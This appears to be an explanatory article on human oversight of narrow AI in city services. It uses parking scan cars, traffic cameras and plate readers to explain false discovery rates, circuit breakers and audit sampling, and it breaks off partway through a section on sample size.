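# Human oversight of AI decisions in city management: accuracy checks, monitoring and the limits of human review

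## What do cities let AI decide, and what does human oversight mean?

City staff make many small decisions, such as which parked cars to fine, how long a light stays green, whether the drawing for a new garage meets the building code, and which restaurant to inspect this week. For some of this work, cities now use narrow AI systems, which are built for one defined task such as reading number plates or measuring distances on a plan. Because a narrow system takes one kind of input and produces one kind of output, a city can, at least in principle, count how often the output is wrong.

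Human oversight is the usual safeguard against wrong outputs, but the term covers very different arrangements. One city may employ an officer who looks at every photograph before a fine goes out. Another may rely on an engineer in a control room, or a manager who reads a quarterly report. Which errors these people can catch depends heavily on the task.

### Three kinds of use

Traffic is the most visible area where cities let AI make decisions. In New York, cameras on buses record vehicles that block bus lanes and bus stops or double-park along the route. The MTA, the authority that runs the buses, sends the video, images, plate number, location and time stamp to the city's transport department. According to the MTA, a city employee reviews each violation before the city issues it. Fines can reach $250. The other large traffic use is signal timing. Detectors count the vehicles approaching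 a junction, and software adjusts the length of the green light throughout the day, without sending a notice to anyone.

In permitting, the system reads building plans. Suppose a city requires a three-metre setback, the distance between a house and the edge of its plot. An applicant uploads a drawing, and the software measures 2.6 metres and marks the spot. A plan examiner then decides whether the mark is right and what the applicant has to change.

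Allocation means choosing whom to inspect, investigate or help. A city has more restaurants than inspectors, so software scores each restaurant on past violations and complaints, and inspectors visit the highest-scoring ones first. The same technique can rank households for a support programme. A high score is a prediction that a visit or an offer of help would be worthwhile, not proof that anyone broke a rule. People with low scores may never learn that they were scored.

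### How much the system does by itself

An AI system can advise, giving an official a score or measurement to use in making a decision. It can prepare a decision that takes effect only if a person approves it. Or it can act alone, so that its output takes effect unless somebody steps in. The same camera might show a parking warden where to look, queue draft fines for an officer to approve, or trigger fines directly. The city chooses the degree of automation when it designs the procedure around the camera.

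A well-known scale of automation levels, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, has adjacent levels for a computer that acts if a human approves and one that gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the person's role changes in kind between these two levels. For example, if a city's only reviewer is out sick, no fines go out if each one needs approval, but all of them go out if the reviewer only has a veto.

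### In, on and over the loop

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has a definition of human oversight that fits city work well. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines it as active monitoring by at least one person who evaluates the system's decisions and can intervene if necessary. That person needs proper training and enough authority to override the system. A clerk who sees every output but is not allowed to change any does not meet this definition, and neither does a manager who can stop the system but never looks at it.

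A human *in the loop* must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human *on the loop* watches the system act on its own and can intervene. A human *over the loop* sets the system's aims and limits and reviews overall results. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a typical failure of each role. Approval gives the strongest control but is slow, and under a heavy caseload it becomes rubber-stamping. Watching preserves speed but depends on attention, which fades. Reviewing overall results works at any scale but detects harm to individuals late. They recommend combining the roles according to what is at stake.

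Timing matters more than the loop metaphor suggests, because a person can prevent a mistake only by acting before the decision takes effect, whether that is hours or days later. A team that reviews last week's fines on Monday can change the settings for the coming week, but it cannot stop a fine that reached a driver on Friday. If the city holds all fines until the Monday review, the same team can stop a wrong fine before it is sent. Baum and Laux, who do not use the term "over the loop", treat periodic review and limits set in advance as two further forms of on-the-loop control.

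Sources differ somewhat on whether an approver counts as an overseer. Under the EDPS's wording, the New York employee who checks violations does, given training and authority. Baum and Laux would say that this employee is part of the decision process, and that oversight has to come from outside it. They accept that one person can hold both roles, although that person then has to judge a process he or she also runs. The dispute is partly about words, but a city that counts its approvers as its oversight may have nobody who checks the approvals.

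Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, spread oversight over several layers. For camera fines, this would mean that a reviewer corrects individual fines, a technical team tracks the error totals over weeks and adjusts the system, and a compliance officer checks that the whole operation follows the law and the contract. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

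Formal authority to override an algorithm does not guarantee effective oversight. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history, and allocated support accordingly. Advisers could override the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. The scheme was national, but the same conditions could easily arise in a city welfare office. The EDPS concludes from such cases that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it acted alone, because a person who accepts an output chiefly because a machine produced it (automation bias) adds nothing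 to the decision.

### What counts as an error

To oversee an AI system, a city needs to measure how often it is wrong, and the term "error rate" is too vague for this. In a hypothetical example, a camera records 100 cars in a bus lane and flags some of them as probable offences. A trained officer later watches the full video of all 100, with the rules at hand, and decides which drivers broke them. This decision is the *reference judgement*, the standard against which the city scores the camera.

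| | Officer finds an offence | Officer finds no offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera flags the car | 18 | 12 (false positives) | 30 |
| Camera does not flag the car | 2 (missed cases) | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A *false positive* is a flag on a car whose driver did nothing wrong, and there are 12. A *missed case* is an offence that the camera did not flag, and there are 2. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that were offences, which is 20 of 100, or 20%.

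The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that the camera wrongly flags, here 12 of 80, or 15%. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flags that are wrong, here 12 of 30, or 40%. Both figures describe the same twelve drivers. A supplier could truthfully report the 15%, or say that the camera handled 86 of 100 cars correctly, even though four in ten of its flags are wrong. Someone who wants to know how many fines are unjust needs the false discovery rate, which changes with the base rate even when the camera stays the same. This complication matters for the parking fines that Dutch municipalities issue from camera cars.

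The table also shows a limit of human approval. An officer who reviews all 30 flags without error will reject the 12 false positives but will never see the 2 cases the camera missed. To find those, someone has to check cars the camera did not flag.

Reference judgements take work because the rules have exceptions. According to New York City's description of its bus-lane cameras, drivers may stop briefly in the lane to pick up or drop off passengers or goods, or enter it to avoid an emergency vehicle. A single photograph cannot show whether a stop was brief, so trained operators watch recorded video. The EDPS notes that a reviewer needs less time to confirm that a picture shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an infraction. Some decisions, such as which of two families needs help first, have no clear right answer even with unlimited time. The EDPS advises giving operators written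 criteria for these discretionary decisions. The reference judgement then measures agreement with those criteria, which is a weaker standard than whether the decision is correct.

Which kind of error does more harm also depends on the decision. If a system misses a bus-lane offence, the city loses one fine, but after a false positive an innocent driver may lose money and spend an afternoon on paperwork. Missed problems are worse when checking building plans, because overlooking a missing fire exit can kill people, while a needless query about a staircase delays the applicant by a few days.

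### Where a person can usefully stand

Four features of a task largely settle whether a person belongs in the loop, on it or over it.

The number of decisions limits how much attention each one can get. Pittsburgh's parking authority, which mounts AI-directed plate readers on its enforcement cars, issues about 30,000 tickets a month, according to CBS News' *Automated cameras blanket Pittsburgh, generating record number of tickets*. In Long Beach, California, speed cameras apply a simple threshold of 11 miles per hour over the limit, and city staff verify the picture before a warning or citation goes out. The cameras produced 130,000 warnings in their first month, and the city has hired 20 people to help with the checking and to test the cameras, according to the Long Beach Post's *If two cars blow past a speed camera, who gets the ticket?* If those 20 had done all the checking and nothing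 else, each would have had to check 6,500 pictures that month, or roughly 300 per working day, which is one every minute and a half. That is enough time to compare a plate number with a photograph but probably not to consider whether an exception applies.

Some decisions must also be made too quickly for a person to review them first. A fine sent by post can wait several days for a reviewer, but a green light can't. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. No human can correct the braking as it happens, but a human can set the sensitivity beforehand and revise it afterwards. Traffic engineers do much the same when they set the shortest and longest green light that the software may choose.

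Another consideration is whether the city can reverse a decision. Under Canada's federal rules, as Darapaneni and colleagues describe them, departments sort automated systems into four impact levels, partly by how reversible their effects are, and the highest level calls for a human in the loop. A camera fine is fairly easy to reverse in principle, and the MTA tells New York drivers they have the right to contest one, but the driver has to notice the error and act on it. Unpaid fines in New York attract extra fees and can lead to a boot, a tow or a blocked registration. The city can also issue a new violation every two hours for the same kind of offence, so an error the reviewer misses could recur several times before the first letter arrives. Appeals also require staff, and Long Beach wants seven more employees to handle the calls and written requests it expects.

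The last feature is whether the city can later find out if a decision was right. A second officer can check a bus-lane decision a month later because the video still exists. But if inspectors visit only the restaurants with high risk scores, the city learns how many of those had problems but not how many of the others did. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, where the true outcome is known only for the cases someone chose to examine.

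The three kinds of use differ on these features, and the two traffic uses are very different from each other.

| Use | How many decisions | Time available | Can the city undo it? | Does the truth come out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fines | Tens of thousands a month in a large programme | Days | Usually, if someone notices the error | Yes, if someone watches the video again |
| Signal timing | A stream of changes at every junction | Seconds | No; only later changes can differ | In part: engineers can measure delay, but not what another timing would have done |
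| Plan checks | Far fewer, each with many details | Days or weeks | Cheaply before construction, at great cost after | Often, through a full manual check or a site visit, though a missed defect can stay hidden for years |
| Allocation | One ranking over thousands of files | Days or months | A needless visit is soon over; harm from a missed danger may be permanent | Mostly only for the cases that staff examined |

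A person can review each camera fine because a fine can wait and the evidence is kept, but the volume of fines makes this difficult. Individual review also works for plan checks, since an examiner has time to open the drawing and look beyond the software's marks. People cannot approve each change to signal timing, so they have to set limits in advance, monitor the system live and review the results. Allocation is harder to oversee because a supervisor can approve every name on an inspection list, with plenty of time and full authority, and still not know whom the list left out.

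## Why can an accurate camera still produce many wrong fines?

At least forty Dutch municipalities now enforce paid parking with *scan cars*, which drive past parked vehicles, photograph them, read the number plates and check whether anyone has paid. The country's data protection authority estimates that more than one in ten of these fines are wrong, even though the plate readers are highly accurate and a person judges every suspected case before a fine goes out.

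The estimate comes from *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026) by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which also coordinates the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands.

### Nine cities, scaled up to forty

At the end of 2024 the AP sent questions to ten municipalities of different sizes across the country. Nine answered, and the tenth said it had no scan car. The AP also read tenders, council documents and news reports, and interviewed suppliers, ombudsmen and an interest group. It does not name the nine municipalities in its results because it was not checking whether particular cities obeyed the law.

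Those cities issued about 1.2 million fines in 2024. The AP scaled this number up by population and estimated that the forty largest municipalities issue 3 to 5 million fines a year, from 250 to 375 million scans. Each fine is the unpaid parking tax plus an enforcement charge, which most cities set at the legal maximum of €78.80. These charges total €250 million to €375 million a year, although the law forbids a city to collect more from them than it spends on enforcement.

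These national totals are rough. The scaling assumes that all forty cities use scan cars and fine at similar rates, but the surveyed cities differ widely. In one of the country's four largest cities, the yearly number of fines equals 80% of the population, while in a smaller city it equals about 5%. The number of scans comes from desk research. These problems affect the share of fines that are wrong less, because the AP calculated it from averages of what the nine cities reported.

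### From the route to the objection

Cities first plan a route for their scan cars. To raise the share of drivers who pay, they send the cars more often to streets where many people did not pay in the past. Some use planning software for this, though the enforcement team always sets the final route. Routes based on past fines could keep sending the cars back to the same neighbourhoods. Suppliers told the AP that, for this reason, their software also sets a minimum number of checks for every district.

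The driver switches the cameras on and off with paddles on the steering wheel, because otherwise they would also record oncoming traffic. Software turns the plate in each photograph into text. The car then checks the plate against the National Parking Register, a database in which the national vehicle authority (RDW) keeps permits and payments by number plate. One supplier says a scan car can check 1,200 parked cars an hour.

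If the register contains a valid permit or payment, the system deletes the photographs. Otherwise it sends them, with the plate number, to the city or its parking contractor. An enforcement officer judges the case and issues the fine by clicking a button. The driver can object to the city and, if that fails, go to court. In six of the nine cities a contractor does all of this work, including handling objections, although each fine is still legally the city's decision.

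### How 0.2% becomes 18%

The AP calculates that 1,000 scans in the nine cities lead to 11 fines on average. Two of the 11 drivers object, and one of them wins. The AP assumes that one more driver per 1,000 scans receives a wrong fine and does not contest it. To keep the example simple, it also assumes that no driver who should have paid avoids a fine. The following table shows the results.

| | Driver owed nothing | Driver should have paid | Total |
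|---|---|---|---|
| Fined | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Not fined | 989 | 0 (assumed) | 989 |
| Total | 991 | 9 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is 2 out of 991, or 0.2%, but 2 of the 11 fines are wrong, a false discovery rate of 18%.

The AP itself puts the false discovery rate at 15%. The difference comes from the number of fines. Elsewhere in the study, the AP says about one scan in 75 leads to a fine. That is 13.3 fines per 1,000 scans, and 2 wrong fines out of 13.3 is 15%. Its national example gives the same rate, with 370 million scans leading to roughly five million fines, about 750,000 of them wrong. Rounding probably explains part of the gap. For instance, about 60% of objections succeed in the national table, rather than one in two.

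It matters more which of these numbers somebody counted. The cities have records of fines, objections and upheld objections, but nobody counted the wrong fines that drivers did not contest. The result depends heavily on that assumption:

| Uncontested wrong fines per 1,000 scans | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 (the AP's assumption) | 0.2% | 18% |
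| 2 | 0.3% | 27% |

The first row involves no guess about uncontested fines, and it is close to the AP's finding that cities cancel about 10% of fines after an objection. The true figure could still be lower, because some cities included fines that they had cancelled for other reasons. The AP's headline estimate of "more than 10%" is therefore plausible, while 15% and 18% only illustrate what the true figure might be.

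Nine of every 11 fined drivers do not object, but that is weak evidence that their fines were right. Some know they should have paid. Others may decide that objecting is not worth the time, or may have no reason to suspect a mistake. In January 2025, none of the nine cities mentioned the scan car in its letters, and only one told drivers they could see the photographs when objecting. The AP concludes that a city can find errors in uncontested fines only by checking a sample of fines afterwards.

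Few cities seem to be checking for wrong fines. Only one of the nine reported both an internal and an external audit of its scan cars. The AP also gives an example list of about twenty items that a city can require its contractor to report, such as average driving speed, scans per hour and the number of fines issued remotely, but the list doesn't include wrong fines or upheld objections. According to Security.NL's *AP vermoedt half miljoen onterechte parkeerboetes door inzet van scanauto's*, the AP advised cities in its press statement to get a better count of wrong fines.

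### Why so small an error rate matters so much

The false discovery rate is high because so few drivers fail to pay. If *b* is the base rate, here the share of parked cars whose drivers should have paid and did not, and *s* is the share of those cars that the process catches, then

false discovery rate = false positive rate × (1 − *b*) / [false positive rate × (1 − *b*) + *s* × *b*]

In the AP's example, 0.9% of drivers did not pay (*b*) and *s* is 100%, so 18% of the fines are wrong. If 5% of drivers did not pay and nothing else changed, fewer than 4% of the fines would be wrong. If only 0.3% did not pay, 40% would be wrong. The bus-lane camera in the previous section did no worse than 40%, even though its false positive rate was 75 times as high, because one in five of the cars it filmed had broken the rules.

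Cities use scan cars to get more drivers to pay for parking. If that works, fewer fines are issued but the number of wrong fines stays about the same, so a larger share of the fines will be wrong. The AP recommends that cities try to minimise this share, called the false discovery rate. A city that follows this advice should also track the number of wrong fines per 1,000 scans. Otherwise it may conclude that the system has become less accurate when in fact more drivers are paying.

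News reports muddled some of these figures. According to the AP's statement, which Blik op nieuws published in *AP: Meer dan 10 procent boetes door scanauto's is onterecht*, 40% to 62% of people who object to their fine succeed. Since only about two in 11 fined drivers object, roughly 9% of everyone fined gets the fine annulled. DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) instead reported that just 40% to 62% of motorists "stay the course" and get their fine annulled, as if the others had given up. The 500,000 wrong fines a year in the headlines corresponds to 10% of five million, so it leaves out most of the uncontested errors in the AP's worked example.

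The AP says in its statement that a fine follows automatically if the driver has not paid, but its study found that a person judges the case first in all nine cities. The study also contradicts itself on the effect of scan cars. An early chapter says that the cities' data are too incomplete for a comparison with enforcement without scan cars, but the conclusion says that scan cars are sharply increasing the share of wrong fines. The data support the first statement. If the error rate stays the same, more checks do mean more wrong fines in total, but this doesn't show that the share is rising.

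### When the plate is right and the fine is wrong

The AP found that cities often treat the plate reader's accuracy as the accuracy of the whole process. Reading the plate only identifies the car, and the lookup only shows whether the register links a permit or payment to that plate. A fine is correct only if the driver had to pay and did not, which can be false even when the camera reads the plate perfectly.

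Disabled parking permits are an example. The permit is a paper card that belongs to a person, who may travel in different cars, so the register does not normally link it to a plate. The driver puts the card behind the windscreen, where the officer checking the photographs may not see it. An app introduced in 2024 lets permit holders link their card to up to three plates, but they need a digital identity and some skill with a phone.

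Someone loading a van or waiting for a passenger may also be exempt from paying. An officer on foot can see a person carrying boxes, but a photograph from a passing car may show only a parked van.

Other wrong fines come from errors in the data. A driver may type the wrong plate into the parking app, or the city may fail to save a change. One resident gave the city a new plate number, but the city did not save it properly, and the resident soon had nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp. The plate reader had probably read the new plate correctly each time.

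It is not always clear whether such a fine counts as wrong. In Zwolle, a man with two cars and one resident's permit received two fines of €81 on consecutive days in September 2025 because his permit was not active for the car on the street. According to Gemeente.nu's *Vergunninghouder moet zelf juiste kenteken activeren* (2026), the court held that the permit holder must activate the right plate himself, so the mistake counted against him even though he had a permit. A city has to decide in its reference judgement whether fines like these are wrong before it measures its error rate.

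The plate reader sometimes fails, for example on a dented plate. One supplier therefore shows officers the colour and make registered to the plate number, so that they can notice if the photograph shows a different car. But a better plate reader would not help the driver with the paper card or the one unloading a van. The lookup clears nearly everyone who paid in the ordinary way, leaving a small group of people who either did not pay or are in unusual situations. A problem that affects one parked car in 500 can therefore account for almost a fifth of all fines.

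### Three ways to review a flag

According to the study's main text, four of the nine cities have people review every flag remotely, three use a hybrid form of review, and two always send someone to the car. The annex instead counts five remote and four hybrid cities, so the forms may not be clearly distinct in practice.

In remote review, officers in a closed office look at several photographs of a car and its plate number, then choose between a fine and no fine. Their screen often also shows the car's colour, model, and history of parking and fines. Employers set no time limit, but the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5, which the AP cites, reported that officers review dozens of images a minute. At 24 a minute, an officer has two and a half seconds for each image, which is long enough to notice a clear mismatch in colour but hardly long enough to search the windscreen for a card.

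Under the hybrid form, an officer in doubt sends a colleague to the car to decide. This reserves the expensive visits for difficult cases, but only if the officer at the screen recognises them. A photograph of a van whose driver is inside a shop gives the officer no reason for doubt. Automation bias could make this worse, because an officer who trusts the system may not realise that information is missing.

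Where an officer always visits the parked car, the scan car only flags possible violations. The officer receives the flag on a phone or tablet, looks the plate up again and inspects the situation before deciding. The officer can walk around the car, read the card behind the windscreen and talk to a driver who is unloading. The workload is considerable but manageable. At 1,200 scans an hour and 11 fines per 1,000 scans, one scan car produces at least 13 flags an hour, or one every four and a half minutes. Delay can also make the check less reliable, because a driver who was unloading may have finished by the time the officer arrives.

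The AP recommends that cities send officers to the spot more often, arguing that they have more information there. This is convincing for paper permits and loading. But the study does not compare how many wrong fines each form of checking produces, and nine cities with different sizes and parking rules would be too few to show which produces fewer. An on-the-spot check also does not help a driver whose permit is missing from the register, unless the driver is there to explain.

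### Fast scans and slow letters

An officer on foot used to leave the ticket under the windscreen wiper, where the driver found it the same day. With a scan car, the city sends a letter or a digital message, which arrives days later. If the scan car passes every day and the letter takes five days, a driver with a registration error has five fines before learning of the first. The city also learns of its mistake later, so it takes longer to correct it.

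Digital post makes the delay worse for some people. Residents can choose to receive government mail through an online mailbox, MijnOverheid. The public broadcaster NOS, which the AP cites, found that people who receive their parking fines only this way get payment reminders twice as often as others. If someone misses the message, the first reminder goes to the same mailbox, and a paper letter follows only after that. An AP spokesperson told the motoring magazine AutoWeek (*Scanauto's leggen massaal onterechte boetes op*) that older people who once agreed to digital mail often do not realise that it includes parking fines.

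Even a driver who reads the letter and objects at once may have to pay first. The payment period ranged from 14 to 30 days in the cities that reported one, and seven of the nine did not suspend the duty to pay during an objection. A few of these changed their policy during 2025. One of the four largest cities allows 14 days and may clamp a car with more than five unpaid fines. The owner then has 24 hours to pay all the fines plus €158 for the clamp, and cannot pay in instalments. Otherwise, the city tows the car for another €461. For six fines of €78.80 each, the fines, clamp and tow total about €1,090, before any parking tax or reminder fees.

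The 14-day minimum comes from a 1990 tax collection law. It treats a parking fine as the late collection of a tax that the person already owed, so it does not allow for mistakes by the city. The government had proposed ten days, which some members of parliament found too short when they debated the law in 1989, even though they expected such assessments to go mainly to businesses. Ordinary traffic fines fall under a different law, which gives drivers eight weeks to pay.

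### Circuit breakers and night runs

A *circuit breaker* is an automatic rule that stops the fines or alerts staff when one car collects too many. In January 2025, five of the nine cities had one, three did not, and one city's answers were unclear. The rules differ so much that the same mistake can cost a driver €236 in one city and more than €1,000 in another.

Suppose a city has stored a resident's plate number incorrectly, and the resident goes on holiday for two weeks, leaving the car parked in the same place. A scan car passes once a day. The table applies the rules of five cities to this case, at €78.80 per fine.

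| Rule in the city | Most fines in 14 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At most three fines in two weeks, then staff investigate | 3 | €236 |
| One fine, then three days without fines, then daily fines while staff contact the owner | 11, if the contact fails | €867 |
| At most one fine a day | 14 | €1,103 |
| One fine per day in the same place and five a day in total, with an early warning for permit holders | 14, if nobody acts on the warning | €1,103 |
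| No circuit breaker; the owner has to contact the city | 14 | €1,103 |

A limit of one fine a day therefore gives this resident no protection, because the scan car only comes once a day. A limit of five a day is even weaker for a car that moves around. The AP points out that it allows 15 fines in less than three days, all payable within two weeks. The city with this limit warns its staff when a permit holder receives three fines in a week, five in two weeks or ten in four weeks, but the warning only helps if staff act on it. This city also clamps cars and does not suspend payment during an objection, whereas the city that stops after three fines does suspend it.

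According to the AP, cities should set the limit by deciding how much harm they will let one driver suffer before they step in. It favours alerting an employee at the third fine, as one city already does, and giving that employee a fixed procedure to follow. Several fines for the same car in a short time can also point to a fault in the data. Objections have been a poor substitute for such alerts. Some errors recurred for years although residents kept objecting, presumably because the cities corrected each fine but not its cause.

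A payment may be missing from the parking register while its computer systems are down for updates. Some parking contractors can therefore do a *night run*, which looks up each flagged plate again at night, when the data should be complete. This catches payments that reached the register late, but not plate numbers that the city stored incorrectly, because those will still be wrong at night. It also cannot detect a paper permit or a driver who was unloading.

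These safeguards should be reviewed whenever scan cars are given a new task. In September 2025, Rotterdam began a trial in which the cars also look for vehicles parked on the pavement. Checking the parking register cannot show whether a vehicle is on the pavement, and the AP recommends a new risk assessment for each added task.

### What the government and the cities replied

On 9 April 2026, the day the news appeared, a member of parliament sent the government thirteen questions about the wrong fines, including whether such a high error rate made prior human review necessary (Schilder, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*). The interior minister answered two months later that the surveyed cities already had human review and that it does not guarantee that mistakes are avoided (Heerma, 2026, *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*).

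He referred most other points to the cities. He wrote that parking enforcement is a local matter and that it would be wrong for him to call municipalities to account for it. He did not know which of them used scan cars. He also noted, correctly, that drivers who win an objection or a court case get their money back, but this does not help those who never object.

The interior ministry alone answered the parliamentary questions about municipal scan cars. According to an internal memo in Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *beantwoording Kamervragen over inzet scanauto's door gemeenten* (2026), the questions hardly touched the justice ministry's work, and the infrastructure ministry was not responsible for municipal parking policy. Although every scan-car fine begins with a lookup in a database of the vehicle authority, which belongs to the infrastructure ministry, the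 memo notes the use of this database but sets it aside because the questions did not mention it.

VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, told AutoWeek that it knew scan cars led to mistakes and that cities refund the money after a successful objection. It also said that it does not supervise its members. The only record of the suppliers' views is their interviews with the AP, which include no response to the AP's estimate of wrong fines.

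The AP also announced that on 1 July 2026 it would check whether all cities with scan cars had entered them in the national Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. In December 2025, five of the nine surveyed cities had not registered theirs. The AP does not appear to have published the result of the July check, but entries in the register suggest that some cities responded. The AP had found no registration for Maastricht or Purmerend. By late June the register contained Maastricht's entry, *Parking enforcement using a mobile scanning vehicle*. Purmerend's entry, *Parking control*, dates from March or earlier.

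Apeldoorn began using a scan car in February 2026. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Scan car*, the city listed it under "other algorithms", although the AP considers such systems "impactful", the register's category for algorithms with real consequences for people. In late October, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported that register entries were still incomplete and that algorithms bought from suppliers were a blind spot. The article covers municipal algorithms in general, but scan cars are usually bought from suppliers.

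## How many decisions must be checked by hand to know the error rate?

A city can estimate how many of its fines are wrong by drawing some at random and having a careful person decide each one again. If about 10% are wrong, checking 1,000 fines is enough to know the rate to within two percentage points, and checking about 3,460 is enough to know it to within one. At three minutes each, one person could check 3,460 fines in about a month. This *audit sample* would replace the Dutch regulator's guess about uncontested wrong fines.

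Missed cases cost far more to measure, because they are rare and lie among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones.

### Figures that look like an error rate

A city needs to draw a sample of decisions to know the error rate. Most cities already have a test score from the supplier, a count of successful appeals and a count of the flags that reviewers rejected, but none of these is a good substitute for a sample.

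A supplier's accuracy score can be far from the figure a city needs. Police in Roseville, California, use Flock Safety plate readers, which compare passing cars with a "hotlist" of stolen and wanted vehicles and send an alert when a plate matches. The department examined 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles and found that the cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71%. Flock says its cameras read more than 96% of plate characters correctly under optimal conditions, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026).

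Both figures can be true. A standard California plate has seven characters. If the software reads each character correctly 96% of the time, and the errors are independent, it reads the whole plate correctly only about 75% of the time (0.96⁷). Very few passing cars are on the hotlist, so misreads that happen to match a listed plate can easily outnumber the real hits. The same base-rate effect is why so many scan-car fines are wrong.

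Conditions in Roseville were not optimal either. Flock points out that the city photographed only the rear of cars, used older hardware, and placed its cameras higher and farther away than the company recommends. The alerts also date from 2023 and 2024, and internal emails described in Carscoops' *This City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* show Flock staff writing new code to fix the problems. We can therefore infer little about Roseville from a score at the supplier's test site, or about other cities and Roseville's current cameras from the city's 71%.

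The police figure appears to include all such alerts, so it has no sampling error for those two years. But it covers only alerts. The department does not report how many stolen cars passed the cameras without triggering an alert, or how many plates the cameras scanned in total, so nobody can calculate the number of missed cases or the false positive rate from this figure.

Sometimes the supplier also controls the data that would reveal its errors. In the Australian state of Victoria, the company Jenoptik runs the cameras that detect phone use and missing seatbelts, manages the AI, and is responsible for the systems that record and verify the offence data, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026). The office concluded that the responsible government department should do more to verify Jenoptik's performance data independently.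 In Baltimore, the speed camera operator had admitted an error rate of 5.2%, and an audit for the city then found about twice as many errors, according to *Maryland*, an article on TheNewspaper.com, a site critical of traffic cameras.

As in the Dutch cities, the count of successful appeals leaves out every wrong fine that a driver pays without objecting. Appeal records can also be incomplete. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General (2026) found that 19% of hearings over traffic camera tickets had no outcome on file.

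The share of flags that reviewers reject depends on how carefully they check. *Management and Operations of the Traffic Camera Safety Program* (2026) describes the process in New Orleans, where staff of the camera contractor check each case before a police officer approves or rejects it. Officers finished 68% of their reviews within ten seconds and 23% within three. If they reject few tickets, the cameras may be accurate, or the officers may be reviewing too quickly to notice mistakes.

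Reviewers also see only what the system passes on. In Queensland, AI cut the number of driver photographs people have to review by 98%, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The reviewers' rejections therefore provide no information about nearly all of the photographs. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists human review among the programme's controls but concludes that the transport department still has to assess how effective these controls are.

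Officers' logs can be just as misleading. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined two months of alerts from plate readers inside police cars. Officers had recovered 337 stolen vehicles after alerts, and in 161 other cases the plate matched but the car was not stolen. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* divided 161 by the 498 combined cases and reported an error rate of 32.3% for Flock. But the data came from Axon's system, not Flock's, and the calculation leaves out most of the alerts. Of 5,911 different plates, 4,575 had the entry "no action taken", which the software also records when an officer enters nothing. Dividing 161 by all 5,911 plates gives 2.7%, which is no better, because nobody knows how many of the 4,575 cars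 were stolen. The Office of the Inspector General warns that the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

### Drawing the sample

Before drawing a sample, the city has to decide which decisions to check. Sampling the system's flags before any human review measures the system's own error rate, while sampling the fines actually sent measures the error rate after review. Drivers care about the second rate, but the city needs both to know whether the reviewers are removing any errors.

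It also has to define in writing what counts as an error. The cameras read the plates of the 161 cars in Los Angeles correctly, so an engineer testing the plate reader would count those alerts as successes, but a driver stopped by police because of an outdated hotlist would not. Police may also want alerts that an ordinary person would call mistakes. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an explanation of one such alert, which was that police had listed the characters 34 DTM and the system flagged a car with the plate 34 10 DTM. The system did this by design, because police sometimes know only part of a plate and want to see every possible match.

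The definition of an error also determines what information a reviewer needs. New Orleans once issued school-zone speeding tickets on days when the schools were closed. The photographs could show a car exceeding the school-zone limit, but a reviewer would need the school calendar to see that the ticket was invalid.

Next, the city takes the complete list of cases from a period, such as all flags from March, and uses a random number generator to choose cases from it. Every case must have a known chance of being chosen. A sample of all the flags from one Tuesday, though easier to take, would greatly overstate the error rate if the payment register was down that day. A sample of cases that officers remember as doubtful would also overstate it. If a file is missing, the city should count it as missing rather than replace it, since files may go missing more often when something went wrong.

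A city has to draw its sample before the records are deleted. Roseville deletes its plate-reader data after 60 days. Dutch cities keep no photographs of cars that the register clears, so a city looking for missed cases would have to set aside a random selection first. It would also need a legal basis for keeping those photographs, because the drivers had probably done nothing wrong.

A trained person then decides each case again without seeing the system's answer, because automation bias could otherwise affect the check as well as the original decision. If the sample contains only flagged cases, the reviewer can infer the system's answer even when the word "flagged" is removed from the file. Mixing in unflagged cases solves this problem, and the city also needs some of them to estimate how many offences it missed.

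An audit that doesn't check the photographs is cheaper but much harder to interpret. The Baltimore City Department of Audits examined the city's speed and red-light cameras for the ten months from July 2017 to April 2018. It found an error rate of at least 2.9% for the speed cameras, or 24,237 tickets, according to *Baltimore, Maryland Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets*. But the city's auditors did not pull the photographs, as independent auditors had done four years earlier. The rate was lower than in the earlier audit, which could mean that the cameras had improved or that the city's auditors missed errors that only the photographs would show.

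### From the number of errors to the size of the sample

Suppose the person checking 1,000 fines finds that 100 are wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but another 1,000 fines might have contained 90 wrong ones, or 115. The usual 95% interval for a rate *p* found in *n* cases is

*p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

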